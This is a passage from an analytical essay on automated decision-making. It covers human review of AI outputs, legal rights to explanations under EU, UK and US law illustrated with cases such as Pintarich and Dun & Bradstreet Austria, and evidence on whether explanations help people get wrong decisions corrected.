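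This problem arises with a tool at Britain's Home Office that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion written for a campaigning organisation, points out that 9 per cent of the summaries in a pilot were inaccurate, though the published figures don't explain what counted as inaccurate. The summaries have no cross-references to the interview, and applicants apparently neither see them nor know that they exist. The lawyers see no difficulty if officials also consider the original material in full. But the tool was meant to save officials time, and it will save them much less if they do that.

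### A letter nobody had decided to send

Requiring a human mind behind every decision can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed details into a template, and a computer system produced and posted a letter that the officer never read. The letter said the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to waive the remaining interest.

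In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two ruled against him. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their view that there was no decision because nobody had gone through a mental process to reach a conclusion. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

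Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves a person reaching a conclusion and then expressing it, but thought this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter, then signed and sent a wrongly typed version without checking it, the tax office could not have disowned it. Kerr saw no difference when the mistake came from a template. He also found it artificial to disregard the part of the letter about interest when the tax office accepted that the same letter recorded a genuine decision about the date of payment.

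The majority thought such situations would probably be rare. Kerr doubted this, and the spread of automated letters since then supports his view. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also calls for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

Under the majority's approach, an agency that never thought about a case can use that fact as a defence. Pasquale wants the opposite result, and a court could reach it by separating whether a decision exists from whether it is flawed. The court could count anything an authorised agency sends out in the form of a decision as one, so that people can rely on it or challenge it. It could then treat the absence of human thought as a fault in the decision, which the affected person could raise. The parent would want this, since a ruling that the refusal letter was "no decision" would leave the family waiting for another one.

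### The defence of the rubber stamp

Officials were approving papers they had barely read long before computers existed. The law professor Adam Samaha has defended some of this. In a passage Pasquale quotes, he explains rubber-stamping partly as a way to achieve "decision quality at tolerable cost" and partly as a response to overwork. A head of department who signs 300 letters prepared by competent staff without reading them may be using her time well. Looking at each for twenty seconds would take an hour and forty minutes and probably improve very few of them.

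On this view, a tired official who glances at a sound reason adds nothing to it. The words, the evidence, the statute and the parent's prospects on appeal all stay the same. Requiring such a cursory review may even do harm, because the parent might trust the letter more on seeing a caseworker's name at the bottom.

The argument is convincing for sound letters, but the agency doesn't know which letters are sound, and it employs a reviewer to find the ones that aren't. The head of department can also rely on competent staff who have read the files. Full automation removes those staff, leaving the signature as the only human check.

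A plan in Nevada would leave little time for the one human check on AI-drafted rulings. The state's employment department intends to use a Google cloud service to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The model would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. At least one human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. If the referee revised it, the department would investigate the discrepancy. Pasquale, citing press reports, says the department estimates that the time for a ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes. In November 2025, he still described the system as a plan.

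People speak at around 150 words a minute and read at around 250, so the transcript of a half-hour hearing would take about 18 minutes to read. A referee who had conducted the hearing might not need to read it, but one who hadn't could check the draft only for obvious faults in the estimated five minutes and couldn't compare it with the evidence.

Experts quoted in the press reports worried that a Nevada court reviewing the ruling might have to leave in place a factual mistake that the referee never noticed, because the court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Judges defer to referees on facts because referees are supposed to have weighed the evidence. If the model did the weighing, the claimant loses the benefit of human judgment both before the referee and in court. An agency has a better case for automating its first decisions when a person will look at the facts afresh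 on appeal. Pasquale attaches the same condition to the fishing licence.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The value of a human check depends on how many errors it catches. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and know the right answers. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 80 per cent of the time when it was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong.

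In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those given error-free advice. They evidently rejected some of the bad advice, but the rest misled them despite their training.

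Evidence from welfare offices is thinner. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result and did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Nobody knows how many of the results were wrong, so we can't tell from this rate what share of the errors clerks caught, even though it looks like rubber-stamping. The 9 per cent figure from the Home Office has the reverse limitation, because it is an estimate of the tool's errors and not of how many an official would have noticed.

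These studies make it unsafe to assume that a reviewer will catch most errors, though they don't yield a single number that would hold for caseworkers. Better models may not help, since a reviewer who sees fewer mistakes has less reason to keep looking. The recruiters in the experiment that Buijsman cites put in less effort with the more accurate system. All these doctors also had the X-ray or the case description in front of them, while the parent's caseworker would have only a file that was already false.

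### Whether the human involvement was meaningful

European data-protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company could try to escape the restriction by having an employee click "approve". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes two obstacles to doing so. In 2017, data-protection authorities adopted guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

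In the SCHUFA case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If the care-allowance caseworkers followed the threshold of 0.50 as closely, the score could count as the decision, even if a caseworker signed the letter.

The largest penalty under these rules went to Uber, which had no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers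 too little about the automated decisions.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying that the company's policies include human reviews.

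The case doesn't settle how much human review is enough. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on "the complete absence of human intervention". It would be harder to judge a firm that hired one person to approve a thousand deactivations a day.

Sales offers a more detailed test for officials who have discretion. They should be able to show that their oversight was more than a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. An organisation chart can establish authority, but competence and attention are much harder to prove. How often an official agrees with the model is poor evidence of either. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95 per cent of cases, and so will a reviewer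 who overrides 5 per cent at random.

Samaha considered "thoughtfulness audits" as a way to detect rubber-stamping, but doubted that anyone could easily define or verify thoughtfulness. He also noted that audits cost money and that the people who can order them often don't want them. Verification may be easier when a machine is involved. The agency could slip 50 old files with known errors into the caseworkers' queue each month and count how many they caught. Airports test baggage screeners similarly. The test would show whether the caseworkers' review catches errors, though not what a caseworker thought about any particular family.

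### The duty to inquire

English public law can also examine what officials know, rather than how hard they think. This approach comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep them, so it had to select pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. In 1976 the House of Lords held that he had acted unlawfully. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had never established whether the council could select pupils without their help.

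Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to officials who act on an AI system's recommendation. The special safeguards in UK data-protection law cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they do not apply when there is a real reviewer, even if the system heavily influenced the result. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on a recommendation must make reasonable inquiries into the facts of the case, the system's suitability for the task, and its reliability. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the statute and the degree of reliance.

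The duty is less demanding than it sounds. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court confirmed that the public authority decides what to investigate, and that judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because facts about a system's reliability can become so central that ignoring them would be irrational. The lawyers who advised Open Rights Group argue that the Home Office has a "heightened" duty. They say that before adopting its asylum tools, it should assess the tools' errors and biases, their effect on the quality of decisions, and the alternatives, and that it should keep monitoring the tools afterwards.

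A caseworker could not supply most of this. Measuring reliability takes a large set of claims with known answers, and a caseworker seldom learns what became of the families she refused. Sales wants courts to ask whether the official considered the system's accuracy in live use and how far its inputs cause what it predicts. Those are questions for a technical team. If courts put them to each reviewer, agencies would probably respond with a standard paragraph in which every caseworker confirmed having considered the model's performance.

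The agency as a whole can answer them, and needs to do so only once for each version of the model, but it would then have to pass the answers on. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal refused to assume that a minister knows whatever civil servants know, so an error rate recorded only in the technical team's files might not count as known to the decision-maker.

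A caseworker can judge whether the system suits the claim in front of her. She can notice that the child panics with strangers and that the model has no input for it. She can judge this better if she knows where the model tends to fail. In the invented test of 10,000 claims described earlier, 400 of the 1,300 refusals were wrong. Suppose the agency investigated those 400 and traced 240 to files that left out night-time care. It could then instruct caseworkers, in a one-page briefing, to telephone every family before refusing a claim and ask what happens at night. At ten minutes a call, 1,300 calls would take about 217 hours, or about 54 minutes for each of the 240 wrongful refusals they could prevent.

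## Whether the person, an expert or a court must be able to check the reason

A telephone call about the child's nights would let the parent correct the file, but not check the agency's claim that the missing nights caused the refusal. The agency could be wrong about its own model, or lying, and the parent couldn't tell from the letter. Someone else may therefore have to check the reason, either an expert acting for the parent or a court that can order the agency to produce the file and the model.

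The parent, an expert and a court would catch different faults. The parent can compare the letter with life at home, without paying anyone, but can't test whether the model works as the letter describes. An expert with access to the model could test that by rerunning it, but knows nothing about the child's nights and would cost more than most families can pay. A judge can force a reluctant agency to hand over documents and can read them without making them public. But judges see only the cases that people bring, and people seldom sue without some sign that something is wrong. If nobody but a court could check the reason for the refusal, the false entry would probably never come before a judge.

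### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that this didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had complied,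 even though it had sent CK nothing new, so she went back to court.

The Vienna Administrative Court now needed to work out exactly what information the company had to give her, so it appointed an expert. The expert said the company should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

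Suppose such a list takes the form of a table showing that a company gives 10 points to people under 30, 20 to people from 30 to 49 and 30 to anyone older, with similar points for address and other factors. A woman of 34 could add up her points and compare the total with her score. But the company could have made up the table to fit her score, so the expert also wanted the scores that the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. If these came with the data behind them, a table that fitted only CK's score would give the wrong totals for other people.

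There were grounds for suspicion because the information the company sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to a refusal over a payment of 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. A company must give this explanation even if its calculations are complex. The main purpose of the right is to let people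 give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

The judges therefore ruled out handing over just the algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment did differ from the score CK received, the company must also explain the difference.

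This standard is designed for the person who receives the explanation and is less ambitious than a standard designed for experts. CK can check her personal data, because Article 15 separately gives her access to it. She can't easily check that the procedure in the explanation is the one the company "actually applied". She had reason to doubt the company only because her good score was inconsistent with the refusal. If it had sent her a bad score with a plausible but false explanation, she would probably have believed both.

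The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business secret, and the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with no information.

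So the company no longer decides whether its claim to secrecy succeeds. But the procedure is slow. Sixty-four months passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and this one. The phone contract would have cost her 640 euros over that time, and the Vienna court still had to apply the new ruling to her case.

### One refused loan under European and British law

The laws that now require explanations differ a great deal in what a person would be told. Suppose Marta applies to a bank for a loan of 6,000 in her local currency. The bank's model refuses her without human involvement because it estimates an 18 per cent chance that she won't repay, and the bank lends only when that chance is below 12 per cent. The estimate is high mainly because the bank's records show that she has been with her employer for four months and spends 31 per cent of her income repaying other loans. She has actually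 worked there for nine years, but the employer changed its name after a merger and the bank's software treated it as a new employer. With the correct record, the estimate would have been 9 per cent.

The GDPR is fully in force and protects Marta in two ways. Article 22 contains the restriction on solely automated decisions described earlier. It allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where the law authorises them or where the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds the right to an explanation, but Marta has to ask for it. After the ruling in CK's case, an adequate reply might read:

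> Our system refused your application automatically. It estimated an 18 per cent chance that you would not repay, and we lend only when that chance is below 12 per cent. It used your income, your repayments on other loans, your time with your employer and your payment history with us. The estimate was high mainly because our records show four months with your employer and because repayments take 31 per cent of your income. If the records had shown two years with your employer, we would have approved the loan. We attach a copy of your data. You can give us your view, contest the refusal and ask a member of staff to review it.

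If a loan officer had genuinely made the decision, Article 22 would not apply, and the bank could dispute whether it owed Marta an account of the logic. Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* would help in that situation, because it covers decisions that someone takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Marta could then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision:

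> We used an AI system to estimate how likely you are to repay, and its estimate determined the outcome. The main elements of the decision were how long you have been in your current job, your repayments on other loans and the limit we set on risk.

It is unclear whether Marta could demand this yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, moved the date for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the package postponed only some of the Act's obligations and left its general date of application unchanged. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so Marta could argue that it already applies. The bank could reply that a right that depends on the high-risk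 category should wait until the rules for that category apply.

Britain has moved in a more permissive direction. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from a general prohibition with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health. Article 22C lists the safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The company must give the person "information about decisions" of this kind, and must enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A bank that did only what those words plainly require could write:

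> We refused your loan application. A computer system took this decision without meaningful human involvement. You can send us your comments, ask for a member of staff to intervene and contest the decision.

Marta could contest this refusal, but the notice contains nothing she could use to do so. Ministers can add to the safeguards by regulation, and the UK's data-protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Marta could also use her separate right of access to get the data. British courts may take account of the ruling in CK's case but don't have to follow it.

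### The same loan in the United States

American credit law has long required lenders to give reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give an applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell her that she can request them. For Marta, the central part of the notice could be one sentence:

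> The principal reasons for our refusal are your length of employment and the size of your existing loan repayments in relation to your income.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the CFPB warned lenders they could not defend a failure to comply by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". In 2023 the CFPB added that lenders could not tick a reason on its sample form unless that reason specifically and accurately described why they had refused. It withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, removing its explanation of how the law applies to such models, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons. A bank that can't say why its model refused Marta would be taking a serious legal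 risk.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI was still pending then and could delay the new law. The new law covers organisations of any size, including public agencies that decide on benefits, if an automated system materially influences a consequential decision. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get more information, correct data and ask for a human review.

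Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), an organisation couldn't merely cite its internal standards or policies. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. An organisation that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for an outcome would be breaking the law.

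But the August draft would let a lender use its federal notice for the reasons and add only the remaining information. Marta's letter would keep the sentence about employment and repayments, followed by something like this:

> This link gives the name, version and developer of the automated system we used, and the types and sources of data it considered. You can ask for your personal data, correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

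A landlord who charged a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to put that score in the notice, but a lender who sent the federal notice wouldn't have to include the score. The state's revised draft, published in October, would let people obtain their scores on request.

California's rules will also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business must tell people before it uses such a system on them, and in most cases must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. People can also ask how the system processed their data, what output it gave and how the business used that output. Marta could receive this:

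> We used the system to decide whether to lend to you. It estimated your risk at 18 per cent from your income, repayments, time with your employer and payment history. We refused your loan because of this estimate, as we refuse loans at 12 per cent or above. You can appeal to a member of staff with authority to approve the loan.

For an ordinary bank loan, though, California might require nothing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado covers several kinds of data that California exempts. One exemption is for personal information that federal financial-privacy law already governs, which probably includes most of a bank's loan file.

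Of these notices, only the GDPR reply shows Marta that the bank recorded her length of employment as four months. The American sentence might still be enough to alert her, because after nine years in the same job she would be puzzled to read that her length of employment was a problem. If she had been there for fourteen months, she would probably have assumed that the bank wanted longer, and the mistake would have gone uncorrected.

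Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised this problem in a comment on Colorado's October draft. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises it with the example of a job applicant. If the employer says only that it considered "employment information", the applicant has nothing to investigate. If it says that it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the count, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Yet under the August draft, "credit score and length of employment" counts as a sufficiently specific reason. Adding the recorded figure would take a lender very little extra work, since its software already used that figure to produce the score.

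### Trade secrets, gaming and other people's data

Companies object most strongly to revealing scores and the formulas behind them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that scores often come from proprietary models, and that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model's logic, which would help competitors and fraudsters. The Chamber wants Colorado to require companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score, but not the score itself.

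The risk depends on how much a company discloses. Suppose a scorecard has ten factors, each divided into five bands, and adds up the points for each band. From her single score, Marta learns only the sum of ten unknown numbers. But if a website returned an exact score for any details she typed in, she could start with one set of answers and then change one factor at a time to each of its four other bands. After 41 tries she could reproduce the whole scorecard. The same principle applies to a more complicated model, though it would take far more tries. The Chamber's argument is a good one against unlimited testing with exact scores, but a weak one against telling each person her own score.

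Giving reasons also carries the risk of gaming mentioned earlier. Marta could move a debt to a lender whose records the bank can't see, which would improve her score but not her ability to repay. The bank therefore has a fair reason not to reveal gaps in its data, but it has no similar reason to hide the four months, since it can ask for payslips before correcting the figure. American lenders have had to give specific reasons since the 1970s, and they still use credit scoring.

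The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection. If a bank told a thief which pattern of payments had led it to block a card, the thief could use that to avoid detection next time. An honest customer whose card was blocked would still need a way to prove who she was, but she could do this without learning the pattern.

In CK's case, the expert's list would have compromised many other people's privacy by showing how the company scored them. Replacing their names with codes wouldn't protect them much if the list still included dates of birth and addresses. But CK didn't need to see the list herself, because a court or an expert could compare it with the company's explanation and tell her whether they matched.

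Companies also dislike naming their sources. Colorado's October draft would require them to name each one, including the sources behind a data broker. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for businesses with many suppliers and would prefer categories such as "public records". If the four months had come from a payroll-data company, Marta wouldn't know from "employment records" where to send a correction. As a fallback, the Chamber suggests naming only the supplier that dealt directly with the company. That seems a reasonable compromise, because Marta could ask the supplier where it got the information.

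### Ways to check without full disclosure

Confidential review lets someone test a claim to secrecy without publishing the secret. In the EU, a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation must show that part to an authority or court. Colorado's August draft would let a company withhold trade secrets if it told the person it had. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Marta would know that the company had withheld something but couldn't use this law to make a judge review it.

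Who takes part in the review also matters. EU rules for lawsuits about stolen trade secrets allow judges to restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one individual from each side as well as the lawyers. The Vienna court considered letting only the authority or the judge see the secret. This could work for a formula, since Marta has nothing to add about the bank's mathematics, but it would work badly for the record of her employment, because neither the authority nor the judge would know about the merger.

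An independent expert could check the explanation more thoroughly. With the model and Marta's data, the expert could confirm the estimate of 18 per cent, then change four months to nine years and see the estimate fall to 9 per cent. The expert could report this without revealing the formula. The expert could also find out if the bank's letter was false and something else had caused the refusal. Marta is unlikely to hire an expert over a loan of 6,000, so a regulator or court would normally have to appoint one.

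The Court of Justice's suggestion about changed data offers an easier check, but it matters who chooses the changes. The bank could truthfully tell Marta that she would have succeeded if her repayments had taken only 15 per cent of her income, but that would not help her find the mistake, for the reasons given earlier about counterfactuals. If Marta could choose, she would enter nine years and get an approval. The bank could limit her to five tries and return only "approved" or "refused". Five such answers can form only 32 patterns, so they would reveal very little about a scorecard with fifty values. A competitor could still pool answers from thousands of applicants, but it would have to recruit them first.

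None of this would catch the tidy, false explanation that CK might have received, because a person who suspects nothing won't ask for an expert or a review. A regulator could look for such explanations without waiting for complaints. It could pick 100 refusals at random, rerun the model on each and compare the results with the letters. If 5 per cent of a large lender's explanations were false, and rerunning the model always exposed them, the regulator would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be about 63 per cent.

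## Whether reasons get wrong decisions corrected, and at what cost

A regulator can check that a bank's letters are accurate, but an accurate letter leads to a correction only if the person who receives it acts on it. The parent has to read the letter, notice the false entry, appeal and win. The best-known experiments on reasons measure whether a reason makes people agree to a request or accept a decision, not whether it helps them get a wrong decision corrected.

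### What an empty reason achieves

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the most famous of these experiments. The researchers approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies".

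When the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94 per cent with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 per cent. The empty reason therefore increased agreement only for small favours, which popular accounts of the experiment tend to leave out. Losing a care allowance is much more serious than waiting for five photocopies, so on these numbers the parent should care what the letter contains.

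Even the result for small favours is uncertain. Those groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and the effect is the difference between nine people agreeing in one group and 14 in another. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, puts the standard error of that 33-point gap (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) at 14 points. When small and large favours are combined, the empty reason's advantage shrinks to 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

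Valerie Folkes later ran three similar experiments at copying machines. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports that people were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reasons. In two of the experiments, Folkes also tried to reproduce the original result and failed, although she had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the original experiment famous.

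In a newer and far larger experiment, reported in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters refusing a daycare place, a university place and an asylum seeker's request to move to another centre. Some letters gave no reason, and others gave only the empty reason that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". The rest stated the general rule, and some of these also gave either the cause of the refusal, such as a lack of free places at the daycare centres the mother had chosen, or what would have led to a different answer.

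When a computer had made the decision, the empty reason raised the average fairness rating by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The general rule raised it by 0.48, the explanation of what would have changed the decision by 1.10, and the specific cause by 1.22. People can therefore tell a real reason from an empty one, but an agency that gives an empty reason, which could go in any letter, still gets about a quarter of the increase in perceived fairness that it would get from giving the specific cause.

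The specific reasons also shrank the gap between ratings of human and automated decisions from around half a point to about 0.2 points. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia likewise found that a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

The letters would presumably have been rated just as highly if they had been false, because participants were reading about invented people, and nobody reading the daycare letter could know whether a place was free.

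### An explanation that discourages appeals

According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release on ResponseSource, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with AI's help. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

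Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The release gives averages but not their spread, which is needed to calculate standardised effect sizes. But the larger fall in the intention to appeal, 0.93 points, is more than a fifth of the distance from 5.26 to the bottom of the scale.

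The researchers present this as good news for courts, because explanations made people feel that the process was fair and that the court respected them. It is good news if the ruling was right, since preventing a hopeless appeal saves everyone time. But the release describes the imagined ruling only as unfavourable, so we can't tell whether it was mistaken. A general account of how an AI system works can't help people judge whether their own appeal would succeed, yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the more specific explanation did.

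An agency could exploit this deliberately. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that a system which explains decisions to claimants needs safeguards against manipulation from inside the agency, so that it reports the actual reasons rather than justifications designed to discourage appeals. It adds that letters written by officials have the same problem. An agency could also end up with the most discouraging letter by accident, if it tested several and kept whichever got the best feedback.

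### Whether people can spot the mistake

A better test would measure whether the explanation helped someone find an error. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) moves toward this with a questionnaire about what people can do with an explanation, including whether it lets them "identify and correct any misunderstandings of my personal situation".

This is much closer to what the parent needs than a question about trust, but the answer is still an opinion. A parent whose explanation mentioned only school hours might find nothing to correct and give the explanation the top score. To measure whether people detect mistakes, researchers have to plant one, or know about a real one, and see who finds it.

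Experiments of that kind have mostly tested people who use a model's advice to make a decision. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model calculated its answer were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to look at. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

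These results suggest that more explanation does not automatically lead to more corrections. They may not apply to the parent, who only has to recognise a false statement about life at home. Still, they are a reason to put the recorded facts in a short list at the top of the letter, where a tired reader will see them.

### How many refusals people appeal

After someone notices a mistake, it still has to be corrected. The best public figures on what happens next come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans through which many older and disabled Americans get their public health coverage. These plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient receives it.

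*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, shows that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers then fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, similar to the 83.2 per cent KFF reported for 2022.

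That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, and leaves more than 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. If those had been appealed and reversed at the same rate, there would have been almost three million more reversals. If people had already appealed every bad refusal, there would have been no more. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but it can't be estimated more precisely from these data.

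A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, people appealed against 6.4 per cent of refusals in 2022 and won only 28.7 per cent of those appeals.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, for 2025, but they don't directly continue the earlier series because they cover only the largest insurers. Those insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so there is no appeal rate for 2025. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal.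 Government inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully, since Medicaid plans without automatic review reversed only 47 per cent of appealed refusals.

Insurers use AI to review requests, but none of these figures separate the decisions that involved AI from the rest. They therefore can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people, or whether patients are less likely to challenge its decisions.

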